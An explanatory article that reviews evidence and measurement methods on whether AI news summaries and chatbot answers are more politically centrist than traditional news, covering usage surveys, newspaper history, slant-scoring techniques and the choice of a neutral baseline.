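# Are AI News Summaries and Chatbot Answers More Centrist Than Traditional News? The Evidence on Political Slant

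## How AI systems now stand between readers and the news

People now follow politics partly through text written by AI systems, which shorten news articles, merge reports from several outlets and answer questions about current events. Researchers have begun to measure the slant of this text, meaning a systematic lean toward one political side in its choice of content, its wording or whom it favours. Much of this work bears on whether the AI version is more centrist than the reporting people would otherwise have read. "Centrist" means close to the midpoint of a political scale, so the term is meaningful only when the scale and midpoint are specified.

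One measurement can't settle the matter. "AI news" covers several products that work differently, and "traditional news" has never had a single political position.

### What the software does

A language model is an AI system that produces text. In the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of writing. In the next stage, post-training, developers shape the model's manner and how it handles sensitive subjects. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a language model that people use through a conversation window. The same kind of software produces the short summaries that search engines, web browsers and some news sites now show.

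The simplest AI news product is a summary of one article. The software sends the article to a model with an instruction to shorten it, and the model returns a paragraph or a few bullet points. A journalist has already decided which events and quotations to include, so the model can only cut and reword. Even so, if a 900-word report on a tax bill quotes a minister, an opposition politician and an economist, an 80-word summary will probably omit at least one of them, and the summary's slant will depend on which one it omits.

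Before a model can summarise several articles, the user or the software has to choose them. The model then has to reconcile them. If one outlet calls a bill "tax relief" and another calls it "a giveaway", the model can adopt one phrase, attribute each phrase to its outlet, or use different wording. It may also keep the points that most of the articles share and omit something that only one reporter had.

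A chatbot answer starts from a question instead of an article. The model can draw on memory, meaning the patterns it retained from its training text, but that text stops at some date and can't cover this week's events. The chatbot can also use web retrieval, which means it searches for and reads web pages before it answers. Many answers mix the two, and the reader sees continuous prose either way. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on research that its author carried out with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, argues that AI companies are closer to authors than to curators because they generate political content, whereas social platforms mostly rank what other people wrote. The essay adds that users can't easily see how an answer was produced.

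In practice the products overlap. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, combine several web pages to respond to a query. According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, Google disables AI Overviews for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of links to original reporting instead. Searches for background on the same events can still bring up a summary, and the institute gives the example of British users' searches about the war in Iran. The same person may therefore read journalists' own words on what happened this morning and a language model's words on why it happened. Questions about why something happened arguably leave more room for slant.

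### How many people get news this way

How many people get news through AI depends heavily on whether one counts those who go to a chatbot for it or those who come across AI text while doing something else.

Few people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. In the Reuters Institute's (2026) survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and only 1% of people named AI as their main source. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the same survey's figures for other routes to news: 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television, and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps.

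In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults in late August 2026, 15% said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Another 20% do so rarely, and 65% never do. Just 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news.

By contrast, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report found that chatbot use for news was not rising in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication. This finding and Pew's may both be right. The Digital News Report measured weekly use and was published in June, while Pew asked about a general habit in late August. Occasional use could have grown while weekly use stayed flat, or the American growth could have come mostly in the middle of the year. American use has probably risen, but the size of the measured increase depends on how the question is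 worded.

Estimates of political use also vary with the wording. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections a few weeks before the vote, although about half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. *AI's Political Architecture* cites a survey by its author and colleagues in which about one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. The higher figure isn't surprising, because asking about politics is a much broader category than looking up an election.

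The second group, people who come across AI text without seeking it out, is far larger. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported that 77% of US adults in Pew's August survey see these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy cautions that people may just be noticing them more. Not all of these summaries concern the news, but they appear in a tool that most Americans use to get it. Luxuan Wang and Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true.

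A separate Reuters Institute survey also found, across countries, that more people come across AI answers and summaries than deliberately use AI for news. Simon (2026), a co-author of the survey, reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. In the six countries with data from earlier years, 9% deliberately used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

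Any slant in chatbots' news answers reaches an audience that is younger, keener on news and more heavily made up of committed partisans than the general public. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report found that 17% of the youngest age group used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use was also high among the heaviest news consumers (18%) and among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%).

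In the institute's survey of chatbot news users in 45 markets, 42% said they ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 34% ask for summaries. When asked why they use chatbots, 35% said they want to compile stories from different outlets. A third ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is, so some readers now also get their opinion of an outlet from a language model.

It is less clear how many of them go on to read the original reporting. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% from search engines. Most of that difference arises because few people use chatbots for news (9% in those markets), and a little under half of those who do say they click through regularly. People tend to overstate such habits in surveys, but browsing records avoid that problem. *Google users are less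 likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) used records from March 2025 to show that people who encountered an AI summary on Google clicked on links to other websites less than people who didn't. Some readers see only the AI text, and never the article's wording that a slant researcher would compare it with.

### What "traditional news" refers to

The idea that newspapers should not take political sides is fairly recent. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, found that 89% of the urban American dailies that covered politics in 1870 openly declared their allegiance to a party. Party papers shaped the news by leaving things out as well as by attacking opponents. When reports of the Crédit Mobilier affair, a bribery scandal involving members of Congress, broke in 1872, many Republican papers omitted the early news that hurt their party. A Republican paper in Albany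 did cover the story, but called it a libel "invented by knaves" and "retailed by fools."

The share of big-city papers that called themselves independent rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920, or to 40% if one leaves out papers that styled themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". Newspapers' language also became less heated. Gentzkow and colleagues found that newspapers printed "slander" about a twelfth as often as "January", a politically neutral word, in the 1850s and a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. Some papers still suppressed awkward stories in the 1920s, but by then most city readers could find those stories in an independent paper.

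A professional norm replaced party loyalty. Schudson's 2001 article *The Objectivity Norm in American Journalism* describes it as a rule that journalists separate facts from values, report only the facts, keep a cool tone and represent each leading side of a controversy fairly. Historians disagree about why it took hold. Gentzkow and colleagues credit bigger markets and cheaper printing, which raised the cost of losing readers through faulty news. Another account, summarised by the sociology site The Society Pages, credits the telegraph, because a news agency that sent the same report to papers of every party needed a text that all of them could print.

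U.S. newspapers also took longer to become less partisan than is usually assumed. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, tracked how much space 414 long-lived papers gave to each party's politicians, institutions and events. Partisanship fell gradually over the whole century, and by nearly as much after 1920 as before. Population, wealth, the spread of radio and television, and the closeness of local elections together explained a noticeable share of the decline, but far from all of it.

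Hirano and Snyder found no return of partisan coverage in newspapers between 1980 and 2018. Broadcasting has a different history. As *AI's Political Architecture* recounts, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters from 1949 to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, until the federal regulator dropped the rule in 1987. Cable channels, talk radio and then the internet brought back openly partisan outlets, alongside newspapers that had largely given up partisanship.

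Readers today can choose general-interest outlets that aim for the middle or outlets that address one side, while wire services such as the Associated Press and Reuters still sell the same reports to clients of every leaning. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (2025) reports a survey about 30 sources. Republicans used and trusted Fox News, Newsmax, Breitbart and The Joe Rogan Experience more than Democrats did, but the reverse was true for a larger number of sources. Only two, Forbes and The Wall Street Journal, were more trusted than distrusted by supporters of both parties (Associated Press, 2025). Rating groups such as AllSides label whole outlets left, centre or right, and researchers often borrow those labels.

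Traditional news therefore spans a range of political slants, and a text from the middle of that range would be to the left of Breitbart and to the right of a progressive magazine. Anyone who calls AI text "more centrist than the news" is measuring slant against a particular baseline, even if they don't say which one.

### Three comparisons inside one question

People who ask whether AI is more centrist than traditional news can mean at least three things, because the comparison involves several AI products and a range of news outlets.

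People who ask whether AI summaries are more centrist than news may be comparing each summary with its own article. A researcher can test this by collecting pairs, scoring the slant of both texts and measuring the difference. The subject, the facts and the original slant are the same within each pair, so any shift comes from the shortening and rewording. This comparison can't show whether the summary is centrist in any wider sense, because a summary of a far-right article could be much milder than its source and still be well to the right of most news.

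The comparison may instead be between a chatbot's answer and coverage of the same subject. A person asks a chatbot about immigration, for example, and a researcher compares the answer with what news outlets, voters or political parties say about it. There is no single source text to check the answer against, so the result depends on the baseline the researcher picks. It also depends on the questions, since a question about a disputed policy calls for a different kind of answer than one about yesterday's vote in parliament.

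The comparison may instead concern the outlets behind the text. When a chatbot uses web retrieval, it reads and cites only some sites, and a researcher can compare those sites with the links a search engine returns for the same query. This comparison does not measure slant in the wording of the answer. A chatbot could cite mostly left-leaning outlets and write an even-handed paragraph from them, or cite a balanced set and write a slanted one.

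Different researchers have studied each of these using different material, and a finding about one doesn't carry over to the others. Suppose, for example, that political slant is scored from −10 (left) to +10 (right), with 0 as the center. A model summarizes an article that scores +6, and the summary scores +3. Someone then asks the same model about the same subject without supplying an article, and the answer scores +2, while the average outlet's coverage scores +1. The summary is more centrist than the article it came from, but the answer is less centrist than the average outlet's coverage.

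## How researchers score political slant

To compare the slant of an article with that of its summary, researchers first turn the wording of each into a number, such as +6 for the article and +3 for the summary. They do this in several ways, and the method they choose affects where the middle of the scale lies and how many texts score near it.

### Mean slant and mean distance

Write s for the score of one text and c for the baseline, the point on the scale that counts as the centre. Researchers can then average a collection of texts in two ways:

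- mean slant = the average of (s − c)
- mean distance from the centre = the average of |s − c|

The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a text two points left of centre and a text two points right of it both count as 2.

Suppose half the texts in a collection score −2, the other half score +2, and c is 0. The mean slant is 0, so the collection is centrist on average, but the mean distance is 2 and no individual text is centrist. If every text scored 0, both averages would be 0. Mean slant is the right measure for checking whether a product favours one party across millions of answers, while mean distance matters more to someone who reads two answers a week. Mean distance can never be smaller than the size of the mean slant, so a small mean distance supports the claim that individual texts are centrist as well as the claim that the collection is centrist on average. A small mean slant supports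 only the claim about the average.

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of measure to 408,464 American news episodes. Its scale runs from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral, and the strength of partisanship is |score − 50|. The broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC had median scores between 49.5 and 50 and stayed close to neutral on every topic. The networks also gave about three-quarters of their airtime to crime and miscellaneous stories, the least partisan subjects on every station. A news source can therefore reduce its average distance from neutral by covering different subjects, without changing how it writes about politics.

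### Ratings of whole outlets

The easiest way to score an article is to use its publisher's rating from a group such as AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check.

AllSides rates outlets using its own review panels, public surveys, reader feedback and outside data. Its reviewers score outlets from −6 to +6, and AllSides defines "Center" as −0.99 to +0.99. To speed up its reviews, AllSides (2026) introduced a procedure in which six people, two each from the left, centre and right, judge 15 headlines and seven full articles from an outlet. The first outlet reviewed this way was The Bulwark, an American political site, which moved from "Lean Right" to "Left" with a score of −3.57. Any earlier study that relied on the old label counted Bulwark articles as right-leaning.

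In AllSides' blind surveys, people rate articles without knowing who published them. AllSides reported a score of −6.57 for The Bulwark from a March 2026 survey of 381 people. The survey scale runs from −9 to +9, so this score isn't directly comparable to −3.57.

Media Bias/Fact Check scores outlets from −10 to +10 with a weighted formula:

score = 0.35 × economic views + 0.35 × social views + 0.15 × balance of straight news + 0.15 × editorial bias

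An outlet that scored −4 on economic views, −4 on social views, 0 on straight news and −2 on editorials would have a total of −3.1. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* labels that total "Left-Center", because the "Least Biased" band covers only −1.9 to +1.9. A researcher who applied the outlet's label to its news reports would mark them all as left of centre, even though a score of 0 means its straight news is balanced.

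Both raters have critics. Wikipedia's *Media Bias/Fact Check* quotes a 2018 review by the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, that called the site's method "in no way scientific." Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025) reports that AllSides now gets most of its revenue from services to clients such as Newsweek and the Associated Press, so it has a commercial interest in some of the companies it rates. AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, told the magazine that the current system is "too confined to the left/right binary."

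For research on AI summaries, a bigger problem is that an outlet's label may not fit an individual article. The evidence on this is mixed. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier collection of 34,737 articles in which about 97% of article labels matched the publisher's. Those articles came from AllSides, which picks stories to show contrasting political takes, so the collection probably contains few routine reports. Television looks much less uniform. Dutta and colleagues found that about 70% of CNN episodes scored from 40 to 60, so labelling all of CNN "left" would misdescribe most of them. Media Bias/Fact Check advises researchers to apply its ratings only to whole outlets.

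Outlet ratings are better suited to measuring the slant of the outlets that a chatbot cites. The researcher collects the links, looks up each outlet's rating and averages the ratings, weighted by number of citations. If an answer links five times to outlets rated 0 and three times to outlets rated −2, the average is −0.75. The average leaves out links to government sites and unrated blogs, so it may describe only part of what the chatbot read. It also depends on how the ratings were made. Media Cloud's *3 Approaches to Quantifying US Partisanship in News Sources* describes scores based on social media sharing, which reflect an outlet's audience more directly than its writing.

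### Phrases borrowed from Congress

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) scored newspapers by their wording. In effect, they estimated how Republican a member of Congress would be if that member used the same language as a given newspaper.

They began by counting the two- and three-word phrases that each party used in the 2005 Congressional Record. For each phrase they computed a statistic that is large when the parties' usage differs by more than chance would explain:

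χ² = (R × D′ − D × R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. Gentzkow and Shapiro removed phrases that newspapers print very rarely or very often, then kept the 1,000 most partisan of those left.

They then fitted a straight line for each phrase, f = a + b × y. Here f is the phrase's share of a member's partisan phrases, and y is the member's ideology, which they took from George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's state or district. If Republicans use a phrase more, b is positive. A newspaper's y is unknown, so they looked for the value that best fits its use of all 1,000 phrases:

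estimated y = sum of b × (f − a) / sum of b²

Two phrases illustrate the method. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. "Death tax" made up 89% of Republicans' uses of the two phrases and 15% of Democrats'. On a scale where the average Republican is +1 and the average Democrat is −1, the Washington Post scores about −1.2, to the left of the average Democrat, because it printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". The conservative Washington Times printed "estate tax" 1.3 times as often as "death tax" and scores about −0.2.

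The index ranks the two newspapers correctly, but its zero point may not represent neutral reporting. "Estate tax" is the tax's ordinary legal name, so a reporter can use it without taking a side. With 1,000 phrases, such quirks partly cancel out, but Gentzkow and Shapiro still say their index compares newspapers with one another, not with unbiased reporting. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) applied a version of the method to AI text and raised a similar worry, that phrases Democrats favour may be more common in everyday English.

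The method can also make a newspaper look slanted because of the subjects it covers. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to drop the Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from the phrase "African American", which Democrats in Congress used far more than Republicans.

The scores are also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the method on members of Congress, the estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' known ideology. Ideology therefore explained about 37% of the variation in scores (0.61 squared), and the rest was noise. They suggest assuming the same proportions for newspapers.

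The phrase-based approach works better on large amounts of text. Rozado tested it on a million articles from 48 outlets and found a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides ratings. Dutta and colleagues trained a similar model on congressional speeches and applied it to single television segments of about 800 words, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.225. Part of that drop must come from the difference between speeches and television talk. But an 800-word segment also contains few of the listed phrases, and an 80-word AI summary may contain none.

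### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples which features of a text go with which label. Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines* describes how the economists Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell gathered more than 100,000 articles that elected officials had posted on social media. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict from an article's text whether a Republican or a Democrat had shared it. The score is a probability, with 0.5 as the natural midpoint, and it matched human readers' judgments more closely than other measures of slant did.

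This kind of classifier can use context that a phrase list ignores, but it also learns any other differences between the two sets of articles. If Republicans share more stories about the border, a neutral report on border crossings may score as Republican. A score of 0.5 could mean that an article gives both parties equal space or that it has no political content, like a hurricane forecast.

Classifiers need little computing power once trained, so some researchers use them to extend a method that needs more. Dutta and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 86,131 television segments, then trained a small network to imitate those scores. They used the network to score the remaining 3.4 million segments, so those results could only be as sound as GPT-4o's.

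### AI judges

GPT-4o was used there as an AI judge, a language model that labels the slant of other texts. Researchers don't need to give an AI judge training examples. They put the text into a prompt and ask for a label or a number. The judge can detect sarcasm, blame and selective quotation that a phrase count would miss, but it may have a slant of its own.

*An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three models to label about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles on two wars as Left (−1), Centre (0) or Right (+1). Two were general-purpose language models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The third was a version of BERT, an older kind of model, that had been trained to classify political text. The researchers deliberately did not define the labels for Gemini and DeepSeek. The table gives the average scores for coverage of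 Israel and Hamas from 2020 to 2024.

| Model | BBC | Guardian | Guardian minus BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.35 | +0.12 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.26 |
| Gemini | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.20 |

For the same articles, BERT's scores put the BBC right of centre, DeepSeek's put it left of centre, and Gemini's put it close to the middle. But all three models place the Guardian to the left of the BBC by a similar amount, between 0.20 and 0.26.

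Mean distance from the centre varies even more between models. With labels of −1, 0 and +1, it is the share of articles a model doesn't label Centre. For the BBC's coverage after the Israel–Hamas war began, that share is 16% with Gemini, 58% with BERT and 66% with DeepSeek. A researcher who wanted to call the BBC centrist could do so by choosing Gemini. Chandra and colleagues had no human labels, so we can't tell from their data which model was most accurate.

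Dutta and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, more thoroughly by rescoring 10,000 television episodes with four other models: Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1. Their main findings held with all five models, including that Fox News was further right than MSNBC was left, and that MSNBC and CNN moved left after the 2016 election while Fox moved right. The scores themselves varied more between models. Compared with GPT-4o's scores, Grok's were more extreme in both directions, Gemini's and DeepSeek's were closer to the centre, and Llama's were slightly further left.

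The two studies can be reconciled because AI judges mostly agree on which of two sources is further left, but disagree on where the centre is and how far a text is from it. A judge's lean can also vary between studies. DeepSeek gave the British articles the most left-leaning scores, but a later version, given a defined 100-point scale, mainly moved the scores for American television toward the middle.

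Comparing an article with its summary is therefore safer than making claims about either one alone. Suppose a judge reports only half of each text's true distance from zero. An article at +6 and a summary at +3 then score +3 and +1.5, so the summary is still half as far from zero as the article. But if the researcher counts everything within two points of zero as centrist, the summary is wrongly labeled centrist. Both studies also judged human journalism, and checks on television transcripts can't rule out that an AI judge might overlook slant in AI-written text if it shares the writing model's tendencies.

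The wording of the prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label full articles and compared its answers with labels from the AllSides collection. The labels matched for 62% of articles when the prompt gave short definitions, 59% when it listed detailed signs of bias, and 68% when it named outlets that usually lean each way. The higher figure may not mean that the model read the articles any better, because the AllSides labels largely follow the publisher and a model can match more of them by guessing the publisher. In a later test on short extracts, 8 of 60 articles got a different label when the prompt asked for a longer explanation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, but researchers would have to repeat these tests to know.

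### Human raters and what agreement proves

Researchers usually test an automatic score by checking whether people agree with it, so the choice of people matters. For a blind survey in May 2026, AllSides recruited 350 people from its own audience and 293 through a survey company. It weighted the answers so that each political group counted equally, so the 49 respondents on the right had as much influence as a group as the 171 who leaned right. The result describes how a politically balanced panel sees an outlet, which may differ from how the public sees it.

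Some researchers ask raters to compare two texts instead of scoring each one. This avoids the problem that one person's "slightly left" is another person's "centre". A standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

If 75% of raters say that A is further left than B, the gap between their strengths is about 1.1. Because the model estimates only gaps, paired comparisons can show that a summary is milder than its article, but not that it is neutral unless one of the texts is an agreed neutral reference.

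One way researchers measure agreement between a judge and human coders is accuracy, the share of labels that match. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when most texts belong to one group. If human coders label 80 of 100 texts Centre, a judge that labels every text Centre is 80% accurate but has detected no slant. This is an extreme case of centre-collapse, the tendency of models to label political text as centrist even when it leans left or right.

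The F1 score exposes that failure. For each label, precision is how often the judge is correct when it uses the label, and recall is the share of texts with that label that the judge finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The judge that always answers "Centre" gets 0.89 for Centre and 0 for both Left and Right, an average of 0.30 across the three labels.

Krippendorff's alpha measures whether coders agree with each other more than chance would predict. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. A high alpha shows that the coders apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, two trained coders labelled 60 short extracts and reached an alpha of 0.93. Compared with the outlet labels, both marked more extracts as "Center",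 and they matched those labels 90% and 82% of the time. The coders shared a higher threshold for what counts as slanted than the one behind the labels.

Dutta and colleagues had three research assistants rate 250 television segments, and GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the assistants' average. The model's ratings agreed with the assistants' about as well as the assistants' ratings agreed with each other. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o detects what the assistants detect, but Dutta and colleagues note that the model and the assistants could share a lean that this comparison wouldn't reveal.

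The 0.92 also depends on the sample, which covers nearly the whole scale. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the texts' true scores have a standard deviation of 25, the judge's scores will have a correlation of 0.93 with the true scores. If the texts are bunched around the middle, with a standard deviation of 5, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.45. So if AI summaries cluster near the centre, a judge that did well on cable news may not reliably tell them apart.

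### Short texts and repeated scores

Even a judge whose scores closely match people's can make summaries look moderate, partly because summaries are short. Suppose each sentence of an article has a one-in-ten chance of containing a slanted phrase. A 30-sentence article has only a 4% chance of containing none. If a computer picked four of those sentences at random, the extract would have a 66% chance of containing none and so scoring as neutral, even though no language model had softened the wording.

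The results from Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. GPT-4o matched 62% of labels on full articles, which averaged 968 words, but about 42% on extracts averaging 77 words. The two sets of articles also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. For their experiment with readers, the researchers drew a third of the extracts from centre-rated outlets, but GPT-4o labelled as Center 38% to 45% of the extracts that readers saw, depending on the length of explanation requested.

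A summary can score as less slanted than the original article because it is shorter and so contains fewer slanted phrases, even if the model's rewording had no effect. The low score is still accurate for people who read only the summary, since they see fewer of those phrases. To separate the effect of rewording from that of length, a researcher can compare the summary's score with that of an equally long extract from the original article, such as its opening paragraph.

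Regression to the mean can produce the same appearance even when the texts are equally long. Every score is part real slant and part error. Articles with the most extreme scores tend to be those whose errors happened to point outward, and a fresh measurement won't repeat that luck. If m is the average score and r is the share of variation that reflects real slant, then

expected second score = m + r × (first score − m)

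If r is 0.37, as Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate, m is 0, and all the noise is new each time, an article that first scored +6 would be expected to score about +2.2 on a second measurement, even if its text had not changed. If a researcher then picked the most slanted articles by score, had a model summarise them, and scored the summaries, the summaries would look much milder even if they preserved the slant exactly.

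This artefact arises when researchers select or group articles by a noisy score and then use that same score as the starting point. They can avoid it by scoring each article twice, using the first score to select or group the articles and the second to compare them with their summaries. The errors in the two scores need to be unrelated. An AI judge set to give its most predictable answer will usually give the same text the same score, mistakes included, so the second score should come from a different judge or from human raters.

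## What could serve as a neutral baseline

Before calling a text centrist, a researcher has to choose c, the point on the left–right scale that counts as the centre. Candidates include the midpoint between the parties and the positions of the source article, the average news outlet and the median citizen. A researcher could also use equal space for each side or the weight of evidence as a baseline, but these are rules for writing, and following either one doesn't put a text at any particular point on the scale.

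In an invented example, an AI system's text about a tax bill scores −0.3 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

| Baseline (invented) | Score | Position of the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Average outlet | −0.6 | 0.3 to the right |
| The public | 0 | 0.3 to the left |
| Midpoint between the parties | +0.1 | 0.4 to the left |

If the public is the centre, the AI text is left of centre but only half as far from it as the average outlet, so it is more centrist than the press. "AI is more centrist than the news" and "AI leans left" would both be accurate titles for a paper reporting these numbers. A researcher who treated the average outlet as neutral would instead report that the AI text leans right.

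### Source articles and outlets

The source article is the obvious baseline for a summary, but a faithful summary of a slanted article is slanted too. If the text at −0.3 summarized an article at −1.5, the software would have made the story much more moderate and misrepresented how the journalist told it. With an opinion column, that would be a clear error because the columnist meant to express that slant.

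The average outlet comes closer to what people would have read without AI, but the result depends on how the outlets are weighted. Suppose the −0.6 is a simple average of three outlets that score −1.2, −0.8 and +0.2. If the outlet at +0.2 has 70% of the readers and the other two have 15% each, the average weighted by audience is −0.16. Against that baseline, the AI text is left of the press and further from the public's position than the press is. Either average also includes any lean that the press has as a whole, so a critic who thinks most newsrooms lean left won't accept a match with them as evidence that a chatbot is neutral.

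### Parties and the public

Parties publish their positions, so anyone can check where a researcher has placed them, but the midpoint shifts when a party moves. The midpoint of +0.1 could come from a left party at −1.0 and a right party at +1.2. If the right party moved to +1.6, the midpoint would rise to +0.3, and the AI text would go from 0.4 to 0.6 left of centre even though its wording hadn't changed. A midpoint also leaves out any view that neither party holds. Where there are many parties, the researcher has to decide how much weight to give small ones, or compare the text with each party separately, as *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) does.

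One possible baseline is the median citizen, who has as many people to their left as to their right. This baseline gives every adult the same weight, and party leaders can't shift it just by changing their platforms. However, the median citizen on taxes is probably not the median citizen on immigration, and perhaps nobody holds the median view on everything. The median also differs between countries, which makes it hard to use as a baseline for a chatbot that serves most of them.

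A more serious objection is that the median citizen can be wrong. If most people believed that crime had risen in a year when it fell, a chatbot that gave the correct figure would count as off centre.

### Equal space and the weight of evidence

One possible baseline is equal space for each side, which a reader can check by counting sentences, without a survey or a scale. The Fairness Doctrine, a looser form of the same idea, required American broadcasters to present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, recounts complaints that some broadcasters avoided contentious subjects because they would have had to give airtime to anyone who wanted it, and that neutrality risked giving fringe views as much airtime as well-supported ones.

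Critics call it false balance when a text gives a weak claim as much room as a strong one and readers conclude that the evidence is evenly split. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that individuals should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed that answer, but false balance remains a problem.

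Under a weight-of-evidence standard, a text gives each claim the prominence its support justifies. Hall argues that a model should state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, and lay out the trade-offs when the evidence is mixed or the question turns on values. But somebody has to decide which questions are settled, a task Hall calls "enormously difficult". Evidence also can't fully answer most policy questions. For example, research might show whether executions deter murder, but not how much retribution should count.

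An accurate answer may also look slanted. In an interview for *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Hall said that people won't always see a factually correct answer as neutral and might even hear bias in the tone of "I'll just tell you facts". If one party made more false claims than the other about a subject, an accurate text would contradict that party more often. A judge that treated each contradiction as slant would then score the text as leaning toward the other party.

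### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no baseline is truly neutral. Moderate views are also a political position, so a text at the midpoint is not neutral. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself puts some values, such as tolerance and civility, ahead of others. It is also impossible to verify that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the AI's designers are hidden.

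They also argue on technical grounds that the text models learn from and the people who help train them may have leanings of their own. And because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give biased answers.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. A model can refuse a political question, which is fair but leaves the user without an answer. It can offer a related fact, but a user who asks how much of the budget schools should get and is told the current share may take that as an endorsement. It can present every reasonable view, at the risk of long answers and false balance, or it can take a side and label the answer as slanted. Across many conversations, a system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or come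 with a published account of its leanings. The eighth approach accepts that individual systems are biased and relies on people having several to choose from, as they do with newspapers.

The researchers also tested how four models from 2024 and early 2025 handled such questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers on political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 20.8%. They also asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers to these questions. Presenting several views seems evasive on a subject like slavery, even if it seems even-handed on tax policy. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

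The argument that neutrality is impossible gives us good reason to distrust anyone who calls a text neutral without saying by what standard. It is a much weaker objection to comparing an article with its summary, because that comparison doesn't require a perfectly neutral reference point.

Other researchers would let readers from all parties judge bias. Hall argues that contested questions have no objectively correct answer against which to measure bias, so Hall, Westwood and Grimmer asked Americans to rate chatbots' answers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule called maximum equal approval. Under this rule, the best answer on a controversial topic is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side approves.

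Suppose 80% of the left and 50% of the right approve of answer A, 65% of each side approve of answer B, and 20% of each side approve of answer C. The rule selects B, because A has the same average approval but is more popular with the left, and C is equally popular with both sides but has much lower approval.

Stray rejects some simpler definitions of neutrality. Accuracy isn't enough, because a text can mislead using only facts. Training a model to have no effect on people's beliefs wouldn't work either, because the model would lie when the truth would change their minds.

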